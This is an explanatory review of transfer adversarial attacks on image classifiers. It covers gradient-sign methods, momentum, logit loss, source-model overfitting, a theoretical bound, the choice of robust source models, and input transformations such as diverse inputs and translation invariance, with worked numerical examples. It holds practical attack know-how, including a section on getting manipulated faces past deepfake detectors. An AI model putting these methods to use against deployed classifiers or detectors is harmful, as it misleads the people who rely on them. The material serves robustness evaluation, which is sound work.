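# Feature mixing and source-model dependence in transfer attacks on image classifiers

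## How a transfer attack is made and scored

A transfer attack tries to make an image classifier give a wrong answer, using an image made without access to that classifier. The attacker alters an image until a second classifier, which they can fully inspect, misclassifies it. They then submit the image to the first classifier in the hope that it will make the same mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, put the share of images that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

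An adversarial image is a photograph with a small, deliberate change that causes a classifier to err and that people usually don't notice. The source model, which many papers call the "surrogate", is the classifier on which the attacker computes that change. The victim model is the classifier the attacker cannot inspect. Many papers call it the "target model", a term unrelated to "targeted attack".

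White-box access means knowing a model's architecture and all its trained weights, which is enough to calculate how any change to the image would change the output. An attacker with black-box access knows neither. Some black-box attackers can send the model trial images and see its outputs, but a transfer attacker sends the victim model only the finished image.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one wrong class chosen in advance, the target class. The difference matters on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because many of those classes are similar. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) gave the example of an untargeted attack that makes a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which is a minor error.

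The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that an attack may change any one colour value in an image. Each pixel has three such values, each between 0 and 255. The usual budget is 16, or 16/255 for researchers who rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio kept to 16 or less on the ground that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

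Developers run transfer attacks on their own classifiers before release to measure how easily an outsider with no access could cause errors. The attacks also expose defences that only make a model's gradients useless. Such defences can stop a white-box attacker but leave the classifier vulnerable to images computed on another model.

### From gradient to altered image

A classifier's raw output is a list of scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss J(x, y) for an image x and a label y is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls.

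An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value, whereas a developer training the model calculates how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ, holds one number for every pixel value in the image. A positive number means that raising that pixel value slightly would raise the loss.

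Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here y is the true label. Every pixel value moves by the whole budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size. They explain why such small changes do so much damage by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. A 299 by 299 pixel colour image has about 268,000 inputs.

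One big step assumes that the gradient at the start still holds at the end. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio replaced it with many small steps of size α, computing a new gradient before each one. This is the iterative version, I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xᵢ₊₁ = Clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y)))

Clip pulls each value back if it has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255.

This example uses three pixel values, a budget of 16 and a step size of 2, and the attack has already run for eight steps. The gradients are invented.

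| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 60 | 250 |
| Permitted range | 84 to 116 | 44 to 76 | 234 to 255 |
| After eight steps | 84 | 48 | 254 |
| Gradient now | −0.003 | +0.007 | +0.040 |
| After a step of 2 | 82 | 50 | 256 |
| After clipping | 84 | 50 | 255 |

The first value had already changed by the maximum allowed amount, so clipping cancels its step. The third stops at 255, the maximum pixel value. The third gradient is more than ten times the size of the first, but both produce a step of 2 before clipping.

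The second value shows a weakness of the method. It had been falling, and one small positive gradient was enough to turn it round. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, steadied the path by keeping a running total g of the gradients so far. Their method, MI-FGSM, is:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y)‖₁

xᵢ₊₁ = Clip(xᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ₊₁))

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts every step on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the running total g carries over to the next step. Dong and colleagues got their best results with μ near 1, and at exactly 1, g is a plain sum of the scaled gradients. In the example, the absolute gradients add up to 0.050, so the scaled gradients are −0.06, +0.14 and +0.80. If the running total after eight steps was −0.90, −1.50 and +0.20, then with μ = 1 it becomes −0.96, −1.36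 and +1.00. The second total is still negative, so the second pixel value keeps falling, to 46. The other two pixel values end where they did before.

Dong and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, and tried them on its successor, Inception-v4. FGSM fooled the source model on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the source on 100% of images but the victim on only 22.8%, an early sign of overfitting to the source model. MI-FGSM also reached 100% on the source and fooled the victim on 48.8%.

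### Targeted attacks, the logit loss and the number of steps

A targeted attack replaces the true label with the target class and reverses the sign of the step, which moves the image towards a lower loss for that class. For years, targeted attacks hardly transferred. Dong's team won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest with the momentum method, but it saw no transfer in the targeted track, so there it attacked a handful of widely used models directly, in 20 or 40 steps.

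Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, attributed much of the difficulty of targeted transfer to short runs and the cross-entropy loss. Write z for the logit of the target class and p for its probability. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is p − 1, so its magnitude shrinks from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.99, and softmax drives p towards 1 quickly. Zhao and colleagues dropped the softmax and used the logit loss, −z. Its derivative is −1 whatever the value of p, so the attack keeps raising the target logit long after p is close to 1 on the source model.

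That account is incomplete because the sign step discards any factor common to all pixels, as does the scaling in MI-FGSM, so in exact arithmetic a uniformly shrinking gradient would have no effect. However, the gradients of the two losses differ in direction, since cross-entropy also lowers the logits of rival classes, and rounding error may matter once p is very close to 1.

Zhao and colleagues computed targeted images on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121, two common classifiers of different design. After 20 steps the two losses had similar success rates, 26.9% for cross-entropy and 29.3% for the logit loss. The rates were 39.4% and 63.3% after 100 steps, and 42.6% and 72.5% after 300. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports a similar rise for the logit loss in separate experiments averaged over five runs: 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% after 20, 100 and 300 steps, for the pair of models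 where that loss did best.

Stopping early can reverse the ranking of two losses. When Zhao and colleagues computed each image on several source models at once, a more elaborate loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but lost to it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

Untargeted attacks level off far sooner than targeted ones because they only need to move the image into any of the other 999 classes. A targeted attack has to build up enough evidence for one particular class that a different model also scores it above every other class. Consistent with this, when Zhao and colleagues removed the budget, the perturbations began to show recognisable traits of the target class. This is why untargeted attacks are customarily run for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026)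 adopted these settings for a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks.

With a budget of 16, an untargeted attack that takes ten steps of 1.6 can just reach that limit. The 300 steps of 2 that Zhao and colleagues used for targeted attacks add up to 600, many times the budget. Most of a targeted run therefore goes into changing which pixels are raised and which are lowered.

### Layers, channels and features

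An image classifier turns pixels into logits through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These intermediate numbers are the features of the image.

In a convolutional network, a layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, write the features of a layer as a block of size C × H × W, for channels, height and width. A layer with 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid has 100,352 features. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while later layers have smaller grids and tend to respond to textures and parts of objects. A final fully connected layer, in which every output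 depends on every input, usually produces the logits. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and the Inception models are all convolutional.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then apply attention, which lets each patch receive a weighted mix of information from all the patches. Distant parts of the image can therefore interact from the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood and the network combines distant regions over many layers. Attack images made on one kind of network often fail on the other. Wang and colleagues found that I-FGSM images computed on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and a standard vision transformer 7.5% of the time.

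### The two test sets

Most of the research uses the same 1,000 pictures. Google Brain collected them for the contest that Dong's team won at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers wanted photographs that no public dataset had used, so that entrants could not have tuned their methods to them. They labelled the pictures with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They kept a further 5,000 images secret for the final scoring. The 1,000 development images, each 299 by 299 pixels with a true label and a target label, became the ImageNet-compatible set.

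CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels. Byun and colleagues drew 1,000 images from its test set, 100 per class, and assigned each a random wrong class as its target. They used these images mainly to attack groups of small networks that other researchers had trained to resist transfer. Success rates on the two datasets are not comparable, because it is much easier to hit one chosen class among ten than one among a thousand.

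### Success rate and transfer rate

The success rate of an untargeted attack on a given model is the share of adversarial images that the model misclassifies. For a targeted attack, it is the share that the model labels as the target class. If the model already misclassifies some of the unaltered photographs, the untargeted rate includes a few successes that the attack did not cause. Dong and colleagues avoided this by using only images that all their models classified correctly.

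The transfer rate is the success rate averaged over the victim models, excluding the source model. The source is excluded because transferability means effectiveness on models other than the one used to generate the image, as the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines it. Many published averages include the source model, where success is often close to 100%, though Dong and colleagues marked the source-model entries with an asterisk.

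Including the source model in the average can severely inflate the transfer rate. Byun and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.8% over ten models for a targeted attack computed on Inception-v3 with random resizing of the image. One of the ten is Inception-v3 itself, at 99.2%. The average over the other nine models is 3.1%.

Including the source model in the average also skews comparisons in favour of whichever attack does best on its own source. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM averages 30.3% over thirteen models and defences and I-FGSM averages 27.7%, a gap of 2.6 points. But FGSM fools the source, ResNet-50, on only 49.2% of images, while I-FGSM fools it on 99.6%. Without ResNet-50, the transfer rates are 28.7% and 21.7%, a gap of 7 points.

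## What it means for an attack to depend on its source model

When a developer trains a classifier for too long, it can overfit, meaning that its weights come to reflect accidents of the training set that other photographs do not share. Its loss on the training photographs keeps falling while its accuracy on new photographs stalls or drops. Researchers also use the term for transfer attacks, where the attacker adjusts the pixels of one image instead of the weights of a network. The source model corresponds to the training set, and the victim models correspond to the test set. An attack overfits to its source model when further steps make it more effective against the source but no more effective, or less effective, against the victims.

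The untargeted results of Dong and colleagues fit this definition because moving from FGSM to I-FGSM raised success on the source model and lowered it on the victim model.

A low transfer rate does not by itself show overfitting, because the source and victim models can differ so much that an attack fails on the victim from the start. A long run does not always overfit either. When Zhao and colleagues ran targeted attacks with the logit loss, success on the victim was still rising between 100 and 300 steps, so the extra fitting to the source also helped on the victim.

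### How far the analogy holds

| | Training a classifier | Making a transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 25.6 million weights (ResNet-50) | About 268,000 pixel values |
| Training sample | 1.28 million photographs (ImageNet) | Usually one source model |
| Test sample | New photographs | New models |

The developer in this table can adjust about 20 weights for every training photograph, while the attacker can adjust 268,000 pixel values for a single model. The perturbation budget limits how far each value can move, but it does little to prevent a close fit, since I-FGSM reaches 100% success on its source model well within the usual budget.

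Using only one source model makes it much harder for an attack to transfer. When a developer trains a classifier, the loss averages over many photographs, so the quirks of any one photograph mostly cancel out. The gradient from a single source model is not averaged with any others, so a change that works only because of that model's particular weights counts as much as one that would work on any classifier. Computing the adversarial image on several source models at once is the closest equivalent to adding training data.

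The weakest premise is that the source and victim models come from the same population. Standard theory about overfitting assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* that the models in a transfer attack don't meet this assumption. In their example, a ResNet-50 source and a vision transformer victim may have learned from the same photographs, but they differ in architecture and training procedure, so they are not random draws from one population.

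Adding enough photographs of the same kind eventually brings a classifier's training and test loss together, but an attacker who adds more ResNets can still produce an image that fails on a transformer. Poor transfer therefore has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. The image may exploit quirks of a single network, in which case averaging over similar networks should help. The victim may also be a different kind of network from the source, and then the attacker needs a different source.

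### How source and victim gradients diverge

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on a source network and, at each iteration, compared its gradient with a second network's gradient for the same image. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. After some initial iterations, the similarity fell as the attack continued, so the later steps followed directions increasingly specific to the source network.

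To trace the cause, they split each network into lower layers, h, and upper layers. They considered networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network the gradient is a product of three factors:

∇ₓJ = [∇ₓh] · [W · D · W · D · … · W] · [p − y]

The factor ∇ₓh links the pixels to the features that the lower layers produce. The middle factor contains the weights W of the upper layers and their activation masks D. Each mask has a 1 for every feature that was above zero for this image and a 0 for the rest, and the gradient passes only through the ones. The last factor, p − y, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

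An invented example with three classes shows how p − y can drive two models apart. Class A is correct, and before the attack both models give it a probability of 0.90 and the other two classes 0.05 each. Their logit gradients are then identical. After several steps on the source, the numbers might be:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source probabilities | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
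| Source logit gradient | −0.95 | +0.90 | +0.05 |
| Victim probabilities | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Victim logit gradient | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

The source gradient now raises almost only B, while the victim's gradient puts three times as much weight on C as on B. The cosine similarity of the two logit gradients has fallen from 1 to 0.73.

Li and colleagues then ran the attack on the source while substituting parts of the victim's gradient for the source's own. Across ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, they swapped in the victim's activation masks, its logit gradient, or both. Either swap alone markedly raised success on the victim. The logit gradient helped more in the early iterations, and the masks helped slightly more by the end.

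One suggested explanation for this dependence is a feedback loop. Because the attacker optimises the image on the source model, the victim's prediction is usually less wrong than the source's, even after one iteration. This difference in predictions makes the two models' gradients differ, so the next step suits the source better than the victim and moves their predictions further apart.

Some improvement from the swaps was to be expected, since any part of the victim's gradient adds information that a real attacker lacks. It is more informative that differences in prediction matter more at first, while differences in which features are active come to matter as much later. The experiment covers only networks of one design. It does not swap ∇ₓh, on the assumption that different models have similar lower layers, which is reasonable for two VGG-19 networks but doubtful for a convolutional network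 and a transformer. Intermediate-level perturbation decay, the method named in the paper's title, is meant to keep the gradients closer by computing part of them from less altered features.

### Loss curves on source and victim

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) compared networks of different design in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. They computed untargeted adversarial images on ResNet-50 with PGD, which repeats the same kind of sign step as I-FGSM. The loss rose rapidly on ResNet-50 but levelled off early on Inception-v3. After ten steps with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, the images fooled DenseNet 37.5% of the time, Inception-v3 16.4% and ConViT-B, a transformer, 5.6%.

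Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the source loss can keep rising long after the source has misclassified the image. That rise is not harmful in itself. This is overfitting because the victim curve stays flat, which matches the "no gain" half of the definition. The curve does not show the outright decline that Dong and colleagues found between FGSM and I-FGSM.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved each model's features from their clean values. They averaged the shift over four victims, two convolutional networks and two transformers. Under PGD, a large shift on the source poorly predicted the shift on the victims, which varied widely from one victim to another. An attacker who watches only the source can therefore mistake a growing shift in its features for progress against the victims.

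Their explanation is that natural images occupy a small, structured region of all possible pixel combinations, and different classifiers roughly agree within it because they all trained on such images. Gradient steps push the image out of that region, to places where training did not force the classifiers to agree. To test this, they resized the image before each gradient calculation, which they treat as a way of pulling it back into the region. The average success rate over twelve victim classifiers rose from 15.2% to 20.2%. However, resizing also stops the attack from relying on exact pixel positions, which could also explain the gain.

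The analogy with training suggests another safeguard. Developers hold back some photographs as a validation set to detect overfitting before the final test, and an attacker can use a second public model in the same way. A method called BETAK uses feedback from such a model, Inception-v3, to choose the perturbation from which the attack starts. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, BETAK raised PGD's average across twelve victim models from 15.2% to 21.0%. But Inception-v3 was one of those twelve, which is like including the validation set in the test score.

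Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, also used Inception-v3 for feedback and excluded it from their ten victim models. The separation is imperfect because two of the ten are defended versions of Inception-v3.

### A bound on the transfer gap

Zheng and colleagues replaced the assumption of a single population with two populations, one of source models and one of victims. They define the risk R of an image as its expected loss over a population, where a high loss means that the attack fails. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 if the attack succeeds on a model and 1 if it fails, so the risk is the failure rate. They begin with an identity:

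R(victims) = [R(victims) − R(sources)] + R(sources)

The bracket is the transfer gap. The attacker can lower R(sources) but cannot observe the gap, so success on the sources alone guarantees nothing. By bounding the two parts separately, Zheng and colleagues arrive at:

R(victims) ≤ R(K sources) + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + sampling penalty

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R(K sources) | Average loss on the K source models that the attacker actually has |
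| Sharpness | The most that this average can rise if the image moves a distance of up to ρ |
| D | Discrepancy between the populations of victims and sources |
| r | The highest risk on the source population that an image may have and still count towards D |
| c₁, c₂ | Constants that trade the discrepancy term against the r term, within limits set by the loss |
| Sampling penalty | Allowance for having K source models instead of the whole population |

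The discrepancy D compares two sets of models only on images within the perturbation budget that already work well against the source models, so it does not measure how different the models are in general. Two models may disagree about many ordinary photographs and still have a small D if the images that fool one also fool the other.

In one version of the theorem, based on a measure called total variation, D is the largest difference between the victims' average loss and the sources' average loss for any such image. Suppose an image fails on 2% of the source population and 70% of the victim population. The transfer gap is 0.68, and D must be at least 0.68 because this image is one of those over which the maximum is taken. The theorem therefore establishes little more than that one image's gap cannot exceed the largest gap for any image of its kind.

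Other versions measure the discrepancy differently and allow a real trade-off. In one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, setting c₁ to 2 halves the discrepancy term but adds at least 2.2r, which is small if the attack almost never fails on the sources.

The sharpness term formalises the common intuition that if a tiny further change would make the image fail on the source models, its success probably depends on their fine details. An image in a flat region, where small changes make little difference, has a better chance on models that differ slightly from the sources. The sampling penalty reflects the limited number of source models. It is a square root with 2(K − 1) in the denominator, so for an attack on a single source model it is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The numerator grows with the number of pixel values, so using a few sources does not help much unless ρ is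 large compared with the budget.

The bound therefore cannot predict a transfer rate, and no attacker could calculate D without access to the victim models. It can, however, guide what an attack should control. Zheng and colleagues note that most earlier methods address only one or two of the terms, and they built an attack that searches for flat regions across source models with deliberately different weaknesses. It beat 23 other attacks in their tests, which supports the guidance but doesn't show how tight the bound is.

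### How much the choice of source matters

Byun and colleagues ran the same targeted attack from two versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training. The other had mild adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The attack randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient, slightly blurs the gradient, and uses momentum. The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Byun and colleagues reported on five transformers, along with means calculated from those rates.

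| Source | ViT | LeViT | ConViT | Twins | PiT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Mildly adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 10.8 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 29.4 | 35.8 | 29.1 |

Changing the source multiplied the mean by five, more than any change of attack did. From the standard source, even Clean Feature Mixup, the strongest of the seven attacks on average, reached a mean of only 21.8% on the same five models.

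Architecture matters just as much. On eight convolutional victims that Byun and colleagues attacked from both ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the resizing attack's average success rate is 45.7% from ResNet-50 and 5.0% from Inception-v3. Similarity between the two models cannot explain this difference, because transfer between them is asymmetric. Inception-v3 assigns the target class to 30.7% of the images computed on ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 assigns it to 4.0% of those computed on Inception-v3. Inception-v3 is a worse source than ResNet-50 even against its own successor, Inception-v4, with a success rate of 7.1% compared with 23.9%.

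The discrepancy D allows for such a lopsided result because it covers only images that do well on the source, and changing the source changes which images those are. A source may also work poorly against nearly every victim because it responds to patterns that few other models use.

How long a source model is trained can affect how well its attacks transfer, even when its architecture and data stay the same. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training set, and saved a copy at every epoch. They attacked each copy with I-FGSM and tried the resulting images on nine victims. For every victim, the best source came from epochs 51 to 55 and did better than the fully trained model. On ImageNet, the best epoch also came about one or two thirds of the way through training, except against two transformers, where the success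 rate stayed low and level.

A popular explanation distinguishes robust features, which remain useful for classification after small changes to the image, from non-robust features, which are predictive but easy to disturb. If networks learn robust features first, a partly trained source should have a larger share of them and produce more general attacks. Gubri and colleagues tested this by training sources on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust ones. Under this explanation, after the initial phase, transfer should decline as training continues on the robust version and improve as it continues on the non-robust version. Instead, transfer from both sources peaked in mid-training and then declined.

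The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, did move the peak in transfer. The standard schedule divides the rate by ten at epoch 50 and again at epoch 100. When Gubri and colleagues instead made a single cut at epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with the cut. When they made no cut, transfer levelled off without peaking. At each cut in the standard schedule, the training loss also became less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

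This is also sharpness, but it concerns changes to the source's weights, whereas the bound of Zheng and colleagues concerns changes to the image. Training that kept the loss flat around the weights improved transfer by up to 47 percentage points over early stopping, with little effect on accuracy on ordinary photographs. Avoiding overfitting to the training set therefore doesn't fully explain what makes a source better.

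### Do robust models make better sources?

Byun and colleagues' result suggests that adversarial training makes a source more useful to an attacker. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Defense That Attacks*. They used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as victims, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with an untargeted momentum method and a budget of 16/255. The table shows average victim accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The averages for unaltered images are calculated from their results for each model.

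| Victims | Unaltered images | Images from standard sources | Images from adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.3 | 32.9 | 26.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 48.1 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained sources did better than standard ones, by about 6 points against standard victims and 35 against adversarially trained ones. The advantage disappeared when the source and victim were closely related models. Against a standard DenseNet-201, images from a standard DenseNet-121 cut accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for images from the adversarially trained version. Standard sources also did better in attacks from EfficientNet-B0 on EfficientNet-B7 and from a tiny vision transformer on a larger one.

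Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a model rely less on textures and more on whole objects, which other models also recognise. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced the output. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feathers and patches of background. The maps are consistent with the explanation, but a few examples are not enough to test it.

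Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, appear to contradict this finding. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong white-box attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten models as sources for nine attacks on the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and the attack's success on the victims lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that the source's robustness is not a significant factor.

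Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. More importantly, Awad and colleagues compared sources with and without adversarial training, while Fenaux and colleagues compared sources that all had a defence, some stronger than others. It is quite possible that adding some robustness to a source helps and that adding more makes little difference.

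The real disagreement is in a separate experiment, where Fenaux and colleagues compared defended sources with undefended ones. This table gives the victims' average error rate over nine attacks, in percent, using a defended source from the middle of the robustness ranking.

| Victims | No attack | Undefended sources | Defended source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
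| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

Awad et al. and Fenaux et al. both found that attacks from defended sources work better against defended victims than attacks from undefended sources do. Benchmarks that use only undefended sources therefore make defences look stronger than they are. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack from an undefended source added 4.6 points to the error rate of defended victims, compared with 17.2 points for the most damaging attack from a defended source. The two teams' results conflict for undefended victims. Awad et al. found that adversarially trained sources had a modest advantage, while Fenaux et al. found that defended sources had a large disadvantage.

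A likely reason is the strength of the training relative to the attack. Awad and colleagues trained their sources against changes of up to 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, eight times as much. Byun and colleagues used a source with even milder training, against changes with a Euclidean length of at most 0.1, while changing every value in a 299 by 299 image by 16/255 gives a length of about 32. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which are the standard budgets in their collection of defended models. An attack limited to changes that its source can withstand has little effect even on that source.

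LGV, one of their nine attacks, gives some support to this reading. It first trains the source further at a high learning rate and without adversarial images, which probably undoes part of the defence. From the same mid-ranked source, LGV raised the error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 victims to 91.9%, while none of the other eight attacks raised it above 30%.

The evidence is not conclusive, because the two studies also differ in their attacks and models, and neither varied the strength of adversarial training while keeping the rest fixed. For now, a source model with mild adversarial training looks like a good choice when the victim is unknown, and one with strong adversarial training only when the victim is known to have a defence.

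### Weak transfer does not prove a victim robust

Since results depend so heavily on the source, a low transfer rate may reflect a poor choice of source instead of a strong victim. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how misleading a low rate can be. Their detectors classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated, and the attacker tries to make a manipulated picture pass as authentic. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated images. They used each detector as the source for attacks on 2,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the attacked images on all the other detectors.

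The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard package of several methods, and CW-EOT, which averages its gradients over small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and added noise. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the source model. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that most detectors resist transfer attacks fairly well.

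Mamede and colleagues then asked how many images could fool a given victim if the attacker had the best source for each one. They excluded sources with the same architecture as the victim, and sources whose training data contained all of the victim's manipulated images. For the average victim, 64.5% of the images still had at least one successful attack from a remaining source. Without these exclusions, the figure was 96.4%.

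They also estimated how many percentage points each shared property adds to the success rate, by comparing pairs of detectors that were alike in every other respect.

| Shared by source and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Earlier training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of manipulated images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

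The best source model depends on the attack as well as the victim. AutoAttack benefits most from a source with the victim's exact architecture. For CW-EOT, a shared training history matters more than a shared architecture. This is a problem for developers who start from a public pretrained model, because an attacker can start from the same one.

These numbers do not carry over directly to ImageNet. With two classes, any error is the one the attacker wants, and the detectors were not especially accurate even before the attack. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

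The 64.5% is also an upper limit. It is based on the best of 60 to 80 combinations of source and attack for each image, and finding the best one requires seeing how the victim responds. An attacker who can submit only one image has to choose a combination without that information.

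## Transforming and mixing the input image

Computing an attack on several source models makes it depend less on any one of them, but an attacker may have only one suitable model. An input transformation is a cheap substitute. It is a random function T, such as a small change of size, that the attacker applies to the current image before computing each gradient:

g = ∇ₓJ(T(x), y)

The transformation affects only the gradient. The attacker adds each step to the untransformed image, and that is the image the victim model receives.

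*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) treats the transformation T as part of the classifier. If f is the source model, then f′(x) = f(T(x)) is also a classifier, and each new T gives a slightly different one. Averaging the gradient over many transformations is therefore the same as attacking a family of models built from f. Some methods average several gradients at every step, while others draw one transformation per step and use momentum to average the gradients across steps.

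This family is much less varied than a set of separately trained models. All its members share the source's architecture and weights, so averaging can only remove quirks that depend on details such as the exact size, position or brightness of the image.

The transformation should change the gradient a lot, but it also has to leave the picture recognisable to the source model. Lin and colleagues ask that the loss on a clean image stay about the same, J(T(x), y) ≈ J(x, y). At a minimum, the source model should still classify the transformed clean image correctly. If the transformation alone makes the model misclassify a dog, f′ is a poor dog classifier, and its gradient contains little information about how to fool a good one.

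### Size, position and brightness

The first widely used method was diverse inputs, or DI, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*:

T(x; p) = pad(resize(x)) with probability p, and x otherwise

One transfer attack enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels and places it at a random position on a black 330-pixel square. This allows more than 10,000 versions of one image. An 18-step run that transforms the image with probability p = 0.5 at each step uses about nine of them. Random resizing and padding had earlier been used as a defence because they disrupt many adversarial images.

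With Inception-v3 as the source and a budget of 15, DI raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5% for I-FGSM and from 36.6% to 63.9% for the momentum attack. Both attacks, with or without DI, fooled the source 99.9% of the time. Xie and colleagues found that at p = 1, when the source receives only transformed images during the attack, success rises further on the victims but falls on the source.

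*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs…* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduces resized diverse inputs (RDI). RDI adds one operation to DI, shrinking the padded image back to its original size.

The translation-invariant method, TI, shifts the image instead. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, start from a weighted sum of losses, Σ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y), where Tᵢⱼ moves the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way, a direct calculation would need 225 gradients per step. By the chain rule, each term contributes the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same distance. If a small shift hardly changes the gradient, the attacker can use the gradient at the unshifted image every time. The sum then consists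 of shifted copies of a single gradient, which amounts to blurring it with a kernel W made of the weights:

g = W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y)

Larger shifts get smaller weights, usually following a bell curve. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle gradient becomes +0.075. Its sign flips, so the pixel now changes in the same direction as its neighbours.

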